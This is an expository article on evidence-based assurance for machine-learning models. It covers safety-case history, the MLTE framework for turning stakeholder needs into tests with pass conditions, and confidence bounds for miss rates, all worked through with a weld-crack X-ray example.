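# Evidence-based assurance for machine-learning systems: linking test results to requirements before deployment

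## What it means to show that a model meets its requirements

Evidence-based assurance means writing down what a machine-learning model must do, measuring whether it does so, and recording the results so that others can check the conclusion before the model is deployed. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, so its developers cannot point to a line of code for each thing it does. Much of the practice comes from older industries, especially nuclear power, where operators have had to explain in writing for decades why a plant is safe enough to run.

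After a model scores well in testing, somebody has to decide whether to use it. Suppose a pipeline company wants software that finds cracks in welds from X-ray images. Its team tests a model on 10,000 images not used in training, 200 of which show a cracked weld, and the model classifies 99% of the 10,000 correctly. A model that always answered "no crack" would get 98% right. The tested model's 100 errors could also all be missed cracks, which would be half of the cracks in the test.

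So the team looks further and finds that the 100 errors are 4 missed cracks and 96 false alarms. This is good news, but it may not be good enough. An experienced engineer who concludes that "it tested well" may be right and may know exactly what the phrase covers, but nobody else does. A colleague who wants to check would have to ask what miss rate the company can accept, who decided on it, where the images came from, and whether the model on the server is still the one the team tested. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023), which presents a testing framework called MLTE, starts from the observation that many organisations want their models to work as intended in production but have no cohesive method for making sure they do.

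Now suppose the company had agreed beforehand that the model must miss no more than 5% of cracked welds in images from its own field crews. Four misses in 200 is 2%. The team stores that result along with the model version, the images and the code that computed the score. A stranger can now start from the requirement and work down to the files, or start from the files and work up to the reason anyone cared about them. (Whether 200 cracked welds are enough to support a limit of 5% is a statistical question, and a stranger can at least ask it.)

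### Requirement, evidence, claim, case

A requirement is a condition that the model or system must meet, stated precisely enough to test, such as the 5% limit. "Finds cracks reliably" is too vague to test. Requirements on a model come from requirements on the system around it. In *Implementing requirements using ML*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson give the example of a model that recognises British road signs, whose requirements follow from those of a self-driving car for use in the UK. They add that the same model can be fit for its purpose in one system and unfit in another. A weld model that misses 2% of cracks might be good enough to double-check a human inspector's work but not to replace the inspector.

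A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, and evidence is whatever establishes the facts behind it, such as test results, simulations, or records of how the team collected its data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that links what people know to what they want to conclude. For example, "The model missed 4 of these 200 cracks" is evidence, and "The model will miss no more than 5% of cracks in the field" is a claim. The argument has to justify extending the test result to thousands of welds that nobody has photographed yet.

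An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *assurance case* reproduces an international definition of the term as a "reasoned, auditable artifact" that supports a top-level claim and includes the argument, the evidence and the explicit assumptions. Claims and their support by argument and evidence are still the essential concepts in the current edition of the vocabulary standard behind that definition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025).

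A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Buhl and colleagues say that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case, because neither explains why the information is sufficient. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

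A system's operating domain is the set of conditions under which it should work and for which the claims about it hold. For the weld model, these might be certain pipe diameters, a certain steel and the company's own X-ray equipment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish safety from performance on this basis. A miss rate describes how a model performs on a set of images, while the harm from a miss depends on what flows through the pipe and who lives next to it.

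### Safety cases before machine learning

The safety case began in the British nuclear industry. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces it to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, after which Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites in 1959. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early legislation, and most accounts date the formal start to that year. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that the Act requires a safety case only indirectly, because it requires a licence and a standard condition of the licence requires an adequate safety case. The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also has licence conditions on periodic review, so operators must revisit the safety case after writing it.

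Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a toxic release followed at Seveso in Italy in 1976. British rules of 1984 then required chemical manufacturers to prepare safety cases. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. The offshore industry adopted them in 1992 and the railways in 1994. The Ministry of Defence added them to its equipment standard in 1996.

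Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, explains why governments might require a safety argument rather than issue more rules. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later the law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. That was a good rule, but it addressed only one hazard. The chemical rules of 1984 instead required each manufacturer to show that it had identified and controlled its own major hazards, because major accidents tend to come from several factors coinciding and, as Cullen puts it, "History is unlikely to repeat itself exactly". Cullen acknowledges that specific rules tell people what to do and that inspectors can enforce them consistently, but notes that they also go out of date and can take responsibility away from the people who run the plant.

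Nobody has shown that safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries and found that they had adopted safety cases because making the reasoning explicit seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. They found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases is better than regulation without them. Aircraft certification does not require safety cases, and aircraft accident rates are extremely low. An official review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, severely criticised how its safety case was written and assessed. There are also anecdotes in favour of safety cases, such as Wilkinson's about an offshore operator who, while preparing one, noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent some £6 million fixing the problem. Wilkinson thinks the main benefit comes from preparing the safety case, more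 than from the finished document. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is anecdotal.

Safety cases came to machine learning from software engineering. According to Paterson and colleagues, engineers turned to them when conventional software spread quickly into safety-related uses. Their group at the University of York has developed a method for building safety cases for the learned parts of autonomous systems. From 2024, developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also took up the idea. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

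*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that the frontier AI literature has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In older industries, a safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. Frontier AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model. The paper points out that an aircraft engine is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash would be a poor basis for the whole argument.

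### Nobody wrote the rules

The engine comparison is a good one, but it has a difficulty that isn't the AI developers' fault. For conventional software in a critical role, engineers write a specification, refine it into a design, turn the design into code and test the code. Under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, a reviewer should be able to trace each requirement to the code and each piece of code back to a requirement. Testing is one of several checks, and someone can also read the program.

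With a trained network, the middle of that route is missing. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the training process and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) replace the source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper quotes a European aviation report that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

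It also puts part of the blame on networks giving different outputs for the same input, which overstates the problem. A weld model with fixed weights will normally give the same answer every time it sees the same image, though a language model that samples its words at random may not. But repeatability doesn't help much in predicting how the model will treat a different image. If a programmer had written "flag every dark line longer than 3 mm", an engineer could read the rule and know how the program treats a line of 4 mm or 40 mm. The weld model may flag the 4 mm line and miss the 40 mm one, and the engineer can't find a rule in the program that explains why.

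Data supplies part of the missing specification. Paterson and colleagues describe machine learning as replacing detailed specifications with representative data sets, which means that a gap in the data is also a gap in the specification. If the training images contain no thick-walled pipe, the specification in effect omits cracks in thick-walled pipe. A team can't close every gap by collecting more data. A single frame of high-definition video contains over six million values, and no data set could include every possible input to a camera on an open road.

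Tests therefore matter more for a trained model than in conventional engineering, where they mostly confirm behaviour that somebody designed. People also rely on them to find out how the model behaves. Lee and colleagues make this point about large generative models, whose capabilities developers discover after training rather than define beforehand. They add two complications that don't apply to the weld model. First, an inspector can cut a weld open to see whether it was cracked, but many tasks have no such settled answer, so evaluators compare the model with whatever people used before. Second, a company that builds on someone else's model may find that the supplier has changed it without notice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists "unintended behaviour" and the limits of human comprehension among the challenges that its guidance on machine learning has to address.

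Older safety methods are still useful. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, safety engineers handled probabilities, human error and drifting conditions long before neural networks. The upper part of a safety case, from hazards down to what each component must achieve, needs little change. The older methods fail at the step from a component's requirement to its implementation, where the team needs test data that it has kept separate from the training data. Ashmore and colleagues also recommend that the surrounding system tolerate an occasional wrong output, since it is unreasonable to expect a learned component to be as reliable as a conventional one.

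### Why existing records fall short

Machine-learning teams already keep records of their work. An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, logs the settings and scores of each training run. A model card is a short document that describes a model and how well it performs. Would these records be enough for the pipeline company to show that its model meets its requirements?

Maffey and colleagues write that trackers help developers record what they did but do not capture how individual metrics connect to outcomes for the system, and that model cards document the model but not the evaluation behind it. They consider a checklist for production readiness and a library of ready-made checks useful, but say that neither associates its evidence with requirements. In the weld example, a tracker would hold the 99%, the 2%, and perhaps the scores of 300 abandoned versions. It would not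 show that the 2% was the figure that mattered, that the limit was 5%, or that the company chose the limit before it saw the result. A reader who finds only the score cannot rule out that the company chose the limit afterward to fit it.

This judgement was about the tools of 2023, and a team can still enter its requirements into a tracker by hand. The logs are worth keeping either way, because they already contain much of what a good evidence record needs. They lack the requirement and the pass condition, which is the value or range required of the measured result.

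### Two meanings of "attested"

The word "attest" can cause confusion because it has a narrower meaning in computer security than in ordinary use. Maffey and colleagues use the ordinary sense when they describe collecting "results that attest to the satisfaction of particular properties", meaning results that are evidence that the model has those properties. In computer security, a cryptographic attestation is a signed statement that lets an outsider verify which software and data produced a result. It often relies on a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment that can prove what code it runs.

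Whether a test result is genuine and whether it bears on the requirement are separate questions. Suppose all 10,000 X-ray images had come from a workshop where a machine does the welding, while the field crews weld by hand. A signed statement could prove that this exact model missed 4 cracks out of 200 on those exact images, but the result would show very little about how the model performs on field welds. Or suppose the team had used well-chosen field images but run the test on somebody's laptop, with no signature. That result would bear directly on the requirement, but an outsider would have to take the company's word for it. Cryptography can establish whether someone swapped the model or edited the score, but it can't make a test relevant or make up for having too few cracked welds in the sample.

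An outsider who wants to rely on the weld model therefore has to be able to follow every one of these links:

1. The company turns what it needs from the system into requirements.
2. Each requirement has a test case: a metric, a way of measuring it and a pass condition.
3. The test produces a result, from enough relevant data to support a conclusion.
4. An evidence record ties the result to the model version, data, code and settings behind it, with proof of origin where outsiders need it.
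5. An argument leads from the records to a claim about the system in its operating domain.
6. Someone with the authority to refuse accepts or rejects the claim, and looks at it again when the model changes.

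## From stakeholder needs to tests with pass conditions

The first two links, from needs to requirements and from requirements to test cases, depend mostly on people agreeing on numbers. Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt") combines a process for reaching that agreement with a Python package that stores the requirements and checks test results against them. Dotterrer recalls in *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE)* starting the project with classmates at Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. A team at the university's Software Engineering Institute now develops it.

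MLTE has changed a good deal since Maffey and colleagues presented it in 2023. Its current documentation covers version 2.6.0. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows a release about every two months between version 2.0.0 in May 2025 and version 2.5.0 in February 2026. The outline of the process is much the same. The developers and the people who want the model negotiate its requirements, and the developers test the model against a baseline. Both sides then negotiate again, this time considering the whole system. The developers test against a longer list of requirements, and the package produces a report.

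### The negotiation and its card

The people who train a model and the people who build the software around it often work apart. Lewis (2024) reports in *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* that model developers have no requirements to test against and no representative test data, while software engineers receive a model without documentation and do not know how to test it. Maffey and colleagues give a typical result, an accurate model that turns out to be too slow for production.

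MLTE therefore starts with a meeting. For the weld model, the participants might be the engineer responsible for the pipeline, an inspector, the programmer of the field software and the data scientist who will train the model. Nobody who lives next to the pipe is there, so the engineer has to speak for them. The participants record what they agree on in a form called the Negotiation Card.

The card begins with the system's goals. Each goal needs a metric and a baseline figure for judging whether the model can achieve it at all. Other fields cover who will use the output and the consequences of a false positive or false negative. For each data set, the team enters where the data came from, who labelled it, any limits on its use, and the share of data under each label. Those shares would have revealed the problem with the 99% score straight away. The card also covers the hardware for training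 and deployment and the format of inputs and outputs.

Suppose the weld team decides that an inspector will read every image and the model will read it too. If the model flags a weld that the inspector has passed, the inspector looks again. A missed crack may stay in service for years, while a false alarm costs a couple of minutes. The team settles on three requirements:

- **R1:** The model misses at most 2% of cracked welds.
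- **R2:** The model flags at most 5% of sound welds.
- **R3:** The model answers within 200 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

R1 is stricter than the 5% limit on missed cracks imagined earlier, and the team agrees on it before running the test. The model gives each image a score and flags those above a cut-off that someone has to choose. Lowering the cut-off catches more cracks but also flags more sound welds, so the team has to settle R1 and R2 together. If it set only R1, a model that flagged every image could meet the requirement.

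### Turning a wish into a number

The inspector probably didn't open the meeting by asking for a miss rate of at most 2%. More likely, somebody said that the model should find cracks reliably. MLTE gets from the wish to the number with quality-attribute scenarios, which come from software architecture. A quality attribute is a property such as speed, robustness or fairness, and a scenario describes a situation in which that property matters. As Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, explain, a scenario has six parts. Here they are for R1:

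| Part | Meaning | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the stimulus comes from | A field crew's X-ray unit |
| Stimulus | What arrives at the system | An image of a cracked weld |
| Environment | The circumstances at the time | Normal operation, with the agreed pipe diameters, steel and X-ray equipment |
| Artifact | The part of the system that receives the stimulus | The weld model |
| Response | What should happen | The model flags the weld |
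| Response measure | How to tell whether the response is good enough | At most 2% of cracked welds go unflagged |

Each entry narrows the meaning of "reliably". The source excludes images from a workshop. The stimulus limits the count to cracked welds, so thousands of easy images of sound welds can't improve the score. The environment excludes images from a damaged detector, so the company needs another scenario if it cares about those. The response is a flag on the weld, with no indication of where the crack is. An inspector who needs the location can object in the meeting, while the scenario is still easy to change.

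For R3, the stimulus is any weld image, the environment is the laptop in the crew's truck, and the response measure is an answer within 200 milliseconds in 99% of cases. The percentage allows for occasional slow answers. MLTE's card has a sample scenario without one, in which a voice-matching system must answer in "at most 5 seconds", so a single slower answer would breach the limit.

Brower-Sinning and colleagues then map the scenario onto a test. The source and stimulus determine what data the team needs. The response and its measure become a measurement and a condition for passing. The environment becomes the context the test must reproduce, such as a slow processor or a faulty input. They omit the artifact because it is always the model.

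Their examples use an imaginary app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. One scenario requires the model to be right at least 90% of the time in every section of the garden, so that good results for roses can't hide bad ones for succulents. The weld team could use the same idea. If 20 of its 200 cracked welds came from the widest pipes and all 4 misses were among them, the model would miss 2% of cracks overall but 20% in those pipes. It would still pass R1 as written, so the team would need a separate limit for each diameter to catch the problem.

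A scenario can also lead to a numerical threshold that doesn't test the requirement. The garden app should recognise flowers in blurry photographs at the same rate as in sharp ones, and Brower-Sinning and colleagues propose checking this with a statistical test for a difference, at the 5% significance level. If the model passes whenever the test finds no significant difference, almost any model will pass on a small set of photographs, because small samples rarely reveal differences. A condition such as "at most 3 percentage points worse on blurry photographs" would be better, provided the team must also show that it has enough photographs to tell whether the model meets it.

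### The test case

A test case in MLTE contains an identifier, a goal, links to the scenarios that it addresses, a measurement and a validator, which is the function that checks the pass condition. There is also room for a note. In pseudocode, R1 looks like this:

```
test case "R1-missed-cracks"
  goal:        check that the model misses few enough cracks
               to serve as a second reader
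  scenario:    R1
  data:        field images of cracked welds, none used in training
  measurement: miss_rate = cracked welds not flagged / all cracked welds
  pass if:     miss_rate <= 0.02
```

The weld model missed 4 of 200 cracks, exactly 2%, so it passes, at least on this small sample. It would have failed if the team had written "less than 2%", or if the model had missed one more crack. For R2, 96 false alarms out of 9,800 sound welds is about 1%, well within the limit of 5%. To test R3, the team could run all 10,000 images on the field laptop and check that at least 9,900 answers arrive within 200 milliseconds. Running them on the data scientist's much faster machine wouldn't show whether the laptop meets the requirement.

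MLTE's user guide includes a sample test case that requires an accuracy of at least 0.98. The sample is only there to show the syntax. If a team copied it without the negotiation, the test case would be formally complete, but a useless model that always answered "no crack" would pass it on the weld images.

### Two rounds of testing

The first round is called IMT, short for "initial model testing" in one part of the documentation and "internal model testing" in another. After training a model, the developers run a few test cases to see whether it beats the baseline. If it doesn't, they check whether anything on the card should change, retrain the model and repeat the test. A model that finds cracks no better than the inspector may not be worth testing for speed, battery use and other requirements.

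System-dependent model testing follows a second negotiation. It works the same way, but the list of test cases is much longer and covers what the surrounding system needs. Brower-Sinning and colleagues limit the flower model to 30% of the processor and 512 MB of memory on the cheap devices that the garden lends to visitors. For the weld model, R3 would probably be added at this stage, when the programmer explains what hardware the crews carry.

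Both rounds test the model as a component. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) divides the life of such a system into a component stage, an integration and deployment stage, and a post-deployment stage. A model that has passed all its MLTE tests still has to work when the programmer connects it to the rest of the software.

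MLTE has a test catalog, a collection of reusable test code sorted by quality attribute, so that developers don't have to write every test from scratch. MLTE's *Test Catalog* page still describes it as under active development. According to *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026), the default catalog has at least one example for each attribute in MLTE's list. The developers expect organisations to add their own tests over time. A second X-ray project could then start from the weld team's code, though it would still need its own limits.

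### When the limit enters the record

The 2023 design had four main parts. A *property* was something the model should have, such as task efficacy or a low training cost, and it was deliberately abstract because a team might assess it in several ways. A *measurement* was a function that assessed something related to the property. Its output was a *result*, which a *validator* compared with an acceptable value or range. In Maffey and colleagues' example, the stored specification lists two properties and no numbers. The validators contain the limits, and the example applies them to results that the team has already saved. A team could therefore follow the example exactly and still choose its limit after seeing the score.

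In MLTE's current design, scenarios and quality attributes take the role of properties, and the validator is part of the test case. Teams normally define the test cases, collect the evidence, validate it and then write the report. This is an improvement because the limit is recorded before the result. But the software doesn't enforce this. The measurement and the validator are both optional fields in MLTE's data format, so a team can save a test case that has no pass condition. MLTE's *test suite validator* also handles test cases without evidence, typically ones that are only informational.

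MLTE stores each piece of evidence under the model's name and version. When it validates the evidence, it saves the test results together with the test cases, so a reader can see which limit applied at the time, as long as the team keeps the old results. The report combines the results with entries from the card and any comments. If the stakeholders are satisfied, the model is considered production-ready in MLTE, meaning that it meets its defined requirements. The report does not show whether the stakeholders forgot a requirement.

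Trusting the store means trusting everyone who can write to it. By default, it is kept only in memory and disappears when the program stops, so a team that wants lasting evidence has to choose a folder or a database. The folder contains ordinary text files, which are convenient to read but would be easy to edit. Developers can type any text as the model's name and version, with no built-in link to the file containing the model's weights. This is fine for a team that trusts its members, but an outsider would want signed records.

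### Where the 2% comes from

Once R1 is in a test case, the computer can apply it without further judgement, but somebody had to choose the 2%. MLTE's card helps with this choice by requiring the team to give a baseline, or a proxy if it cannot measure the goal directly, with a reason to think that the proxy predicts success. The team also has to write down the risks of each kind of error. In the card's voice-matching example, the target is an accuracy above 90% and the baseline is human accuracy of about 60%. The baseline explains why 65% might already be useful, but not why the target is 90% rather than 80% or 99%.

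The weld team can do better by working backward from the limit for the whole system. Suppose inspectors working alone miss 10% of cracks, and the company has decided that no more than 2% may get past both the inspector and the model. If the inspector and the model made their mistakes independently, a model that missed 20% of cracks would be good enough, since 20% of 10% is 2%. But faint cracks are hard for both to detect. R1 assumes the worst case, in which the inspector also misses every crack the model misses, so the model itself may miss no more than 2%.

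The limit could therefore be 2% or 20%, depending on how often the inspectors and the model miss the same cracks. Readers can't tell this from the number alone, so the reasoning belongs next to it on the card. The reasoning also shows what evidence would justify a looser limit, namely a study in which inspectors and the model read the same cracked welds, with a count of the cracks both missed.

The company still has to justify the 2% for the inspector and model together. That figure should come from an analysis of the harm that a missed crack can do before the next inspection.

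R2 comes from the inspectors' workload. In 10,000 images with 9,800 sound welds, a 5% false-alarm rate means 490 unnecessary second looks, which take about 16 hours at two minutes each. A model that exactly met R1 and R2 would also flag 196 of the 200 cracked welds, so about 70% of its flags would be false. Inspectors who find nothing behind most flags may start checking less carefully, which would make R2 matter for safety as well as workload.

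The team chose R3's 200-millisecond limit mostly for convenience, so that inspectors wouldn't have to wait between images, and 300 might have done just as well. The 512 MB memory limit in the garden example is better founded, because that is how much memory the loaned devices have. Most thresholds have no such physical basis. Listing 2%, 5% and 200 milliseconds on the same card makes them look equally firm, even though exceeding one of them could leave a dangerous pipe in service and exceeding the time limit would only make inspectors wait longer.

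### After a failed test

If the model had missed 5 cracks instead of 4, its miss rate would be 2.5% and it would fail R1. The team could retrain it, collect more images of the kind of crack it missed, or change the limit to 3%.

MLTE allows all of these. If the stakeholders are unhappy with the results, they negotiate again and consider, among other things, whether the requirements were realistic. This freedom is useful because people often learn what is possible only by trying. Maffey and colleagues note that performance goals commonly evolve in an early exploratory phase, so they built two rounds of negotiation into the process. If the crews' laptops turn out to need 250 milliseconds, relaxing R3 is probably more sensible than buying new laptops.

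A card can look the same whether a limit was revised for a good reason or just to let the model pass. A reader who doesn't know the history and finds a limit of 3% and a result of 2.5% sees only that the model passed. MLTE's documentation doesn't name anyone who must approve a changed limit. The package can attach a user name to each edit, but in a script the user supplies that name, and the password is optional.

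A reasonable rule would let whoever is accountable for the consequences decide whether to relax a requirement. The engineer responsible for the pipeline could relax R1, the head of inspection R2, and the owner of the field software R3. The data scientist, who most wants the model to pass, should be able to propose a change but not approve one. The record should keep the old limit, the date and the reason, and the reason should be one that would have been convincing before the test. A measurement showing that inspectors and the model miss different cracks might qualify, but exceeding the limit by only one crack doesn't, because the same argument would apply just as well to the next crack.

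A team can also revise a requirement without changing its threshold. If the 5 missed cracks were all in the widest pipes, the team could exclude those pipes from the operating domain and report no misses on the rest. This may be the right decision, as the model would no longer run where it does badly. But the team would still be changing the requirement after seeing the result, so the change needs the same approval and a fresh test. Repeated testing has a similar effect. MLTE encourages teams to repeat the first round until the model beats its thresholds, and a team that keeps using the same 200 cracked welds will gradually pick a model that suits those welds.

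### What resists measurement

Although a weld either has a crack or doesn't, someone has to decide which images show cracked welds before R1 can be measured. The card has a field for the labelling method, with the example entry "Hand labeled by a single domain expert." If an expert labels the weld images by eye, a weld whose crack is too faint for the expert to see is labelled sound, and a model that misses the crack is scored as correct. The measured miss rate then covers only the cracks that a person can see, although the model is meant to catch the ones that a person overlooks. To measure those, the company would have to cut open at least a sample of the welds or examine them with another method.

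Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 people about testing machine-learning components. The most common worries were that behaviour depends on the data and that the right answer is hard to establish, especially for large language models. One participant pointed out that testers who don't know what a language model was trained on can't be sure the test questions weren't in its training data.

The survey was part of an effort to list the qualities that a team can test on a model alone. Lewis and colleagues collected 163 quality attributes from international standards and earlier studies, merged the duplicates into 80 groups and sorted these by where testing is possible. This left 30 attributes in 7 categories, which now guide the negotiation in MLTE. They assigned ten of the 80 groups strictly to the whole system. Co-existence, a product's ability to run alongside others without harming them, cannot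 be assessed on the model alone, but it can still lead to requirements on the model, such as a memory limit. For the weld project, the most important property of this kind is whether inspectors find more cracks with the model than without it. No test of R1 can show this, because inspectors who rely on the model may read the images less carefully.

The participants rated resistance to malicious use as the hardest attribute to test, followed by resilience, societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. Response time and use of computing resources were among the easiest. This is roughly as expected, since timing the system is enough to check R3, while no finite list of attacks covers everything an attacker might try. Attributes related to ethics and social impact also received the most votes as unimportant to test. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people may think the effort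 isn't worth it, or assume that somebody deals with them elsewhere.

Teams often get around this problem by measuring something related. The garden app should teach visitors which features identify a flower, but the test case checks only that the model returns a heat map, a picture highlighting the pixels that most influenced its answer, with every identification. A model could pass this test with heat maps that no visitor understands. The test is still worth having because a missing heat map would be a failure, but the team should record it as a test that the heat map exists. Finding out whether visitors learn anything from it would take a study with visitors.

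### Use in the US military, and whether MLTE works

The main known user of MLTE is the Army's AI Integration Center. Lewis's 2024 presentation to a defence conference states that the Center co-developed MLTE and uses it in developing models, "with very positive feedback and results", but gives no figures. Brower-Sinning and colleagues report that several teams adopted MLTE at an unnamed organisation, which builds mostly computer-vision and prediction models for use in the field. Many of its models had been failing during integration, testing and operation, and the teams often had to work from vague system requirements. Developers and product owners told the researchers that MLTE made data scientists think beyond model performance and caught failures in testing that would otherwise have appeared in production. The researchers do not report how many failures there were before or after the teams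 adopted MLTE.

Maffey and colleagues had not evaluated MLTE empirically by 2023, but they planned an interview study. No user study of MLTE seems to have appeared since, and Lewis and colleagues still listed one among their next steps in February 2026. They surveyed people about the list of attributes, not about MLTE. All 22 participants agreed that considering quality attributes helps to find problems before production, which is encouraging but is only their opinion. In answers about what people usually test or should test, accuracy and similar measures made up about 19%, and the next most common attributes made up about 6% each. Lewis and colleagues call this overwhelming dominance, which seems too strong for 19%.

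Public uptake looks small. The ecosyste.ms page for *mlte-python*, the package's earlier name, shows 885 downloads in a month, 17 GitHub stars and one other project that depended on it. These figures might not include use by military teams on closed networks.

Lewis describes a Software Engineering Institute plan that could produce better evidence by extending MLTE across the three kinds of testing that a US defence system goes through: by the contractor, by the government during development, and in the field under realistic conditions. Separate organisations now run these tests and exchange little information, and a fault in the model may appear only in the field. Under the plan, the contractor would hand over its test code and results so that government testers could rerun and extend them. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) also urges programmes to involve testers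 from the start of development, partly because rapid changes to a system make it hard to generalise from any particular test.

Lewis names a measure of success, the time from the government's decision that a system is ready until the system passes all its field tests. If MLTE works as its developers hope, this time should get shorter. Comparing projects with and without MLTE could show whether it does.

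## How much a set of test results can support

The model passes R1 if it misses at most 2% of the cracks in the test. But the pipeline company cares about the cracks that the model will miss in the field, and a model can do better on a few hundred images than in years of use just by luck. In the first test, the model missed 4 of 200 cracks and passed. It could easily have missed 2 or 7 in another 200 cracked welds from the same pipelines.

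Suppose the team now collects 1,000 cracked welds from its field crews, none of them used in training, and the model misses 15. The measured miss rate is 1.5%, which is below the limit. Whether it is far enough below depends on how high the model's true miss rate could be and still plausibly produce this result.

### From a measured rate to a bound

If the model's true miss rate is p, and each cracked weld in the test is an independent draw from the welds that the model will meet in use, the number of misses X among n welds follows the binomial distribution. The chance of x misses or fewer is

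```
P(X ≤ x) = sum over k = 0, 1, ..., x of  C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)
```

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k welds out of n. With n = 1,000 and x = 15, different values of p give these results:

| True miss rate | Chance of 15 or fewer misses |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 57% |
| 2.0% | 15% |
| 2.3% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 2% |

A model that misses exactly 2% of cracks would do this well 15% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a 2% miss rate. The one-sided 95% confidence bound is the miss rate at which that chance drops to 5%, here about 2.3%. Since 2.3% is above the limit, the test hasn't shown whether the model meets R1.

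This is the Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, also uses it in reverse to find how many failures a test can allow. A model with a true miss rate of 2% has a 3.8% chance of missing 12 or fewer cracks out of 1,000, and a 6.4% chance of missing 13 or fewer. The team can therefore accept at most 12 misses, and the last line of the test case should change:

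```
  pass if:     upper_bound_95(misses, cracked welds) <= 0.02
```

Under this condition the first test fails, because 4 misses in 200 cracked welds give a bound of about 4.5%. This just supports the looser 5% limit that the company first considered, but it is well above the limit in R1. With only 200 cracked welds, the model would have to find every one to meet R1. The results do meet R2, since 96 false alarms in 9,800 sound welds give a bound of about 1.2% against a limit of 5%.

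The 95% describes how often the method works, not the chance that this particular model meets the requirement. Scholz (2007) explains that the bounds are "exact" in the sense that their minimum probability of covering the true value equals the chosen confidence level. They usually cover it slightly more often than that, because misses come in whole numbers. For example, the rule of 12 misses carries a risk of 3.8% because no whole number of misses gives exactly 5%.

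One common mistake in applying the method is to use the wrong n. R1 concerns cracked welds, so n is the 1,000 cracked welds tested, however many sound welds the team also tested. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which people marked 300 texts as containing a given feature and the model found 264 of them. The interval for the model's 88% success rate depends on those 300 texts, not on the size of the whole collection.

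The textbook formula for a confidence interval is unreliable for small tests. It gives the measured rate r plus or minus a multiple of √(r(1−r)/n), where n is the number of test cases. If a model misses none of 20 cracks, both r and the margin are zero, which wrongly implies that the model never misses a crack. NIST's *Confidence intervals* warns that such approximations may not be accurate enough when samples are small or failures are few, and gives an exact calculation in which 4 defects among 20 items lead to a 90% interval from 7% to 40%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small tests of language models and found that textbook intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should.

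The stricter condition can fail a model that meets R1. For example, a model with a true miss rate of 1.5% meets R1 but has only about a 27% chance of missing 12 or fewer cracks out of 1,000. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a true miss rate of about 0.87%. A larger test would reject fewer models that meet R1. With 5,000 cracked welds, the team could accept a measured miss rate of almost 1.7%, and the 1.5% model would pass more than 80% of the time. But only 1 weld in 50 was cracked in the first test, so at that rate the crews would have to X-ray about 250,000 welds to find 5,000 cracked ones.

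### When nothing fails

The calculation is simplest for a test with no failures. The chance that a model with failure rate p gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)
```

rounded up to a whole number. For small p this is close to 3/p, so halving the failure rate that the team wants to rule out doubles the number of cases it needs.

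| Limit on the miss rate | Cracked welds needed, with no misses | Welds to X-ray if 1 in 50 is cracked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 3,000 |
| 2% | 149 | about 7,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 150,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 150 million |

The test set must include at least 149 cracked welds to show that the model meets R1 if the model misses none of them, and at least 236 if it misses one.

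The confidence level and the failure rate are easy to mix up. Collins's summary gives 29 runs without a failure as the requirement for a client who wants 90% confidence in 95% reliability. But 29 runs give 95% confidence in 90% reliability, as the calculation later in the same guide confirms, and the client would need 45.

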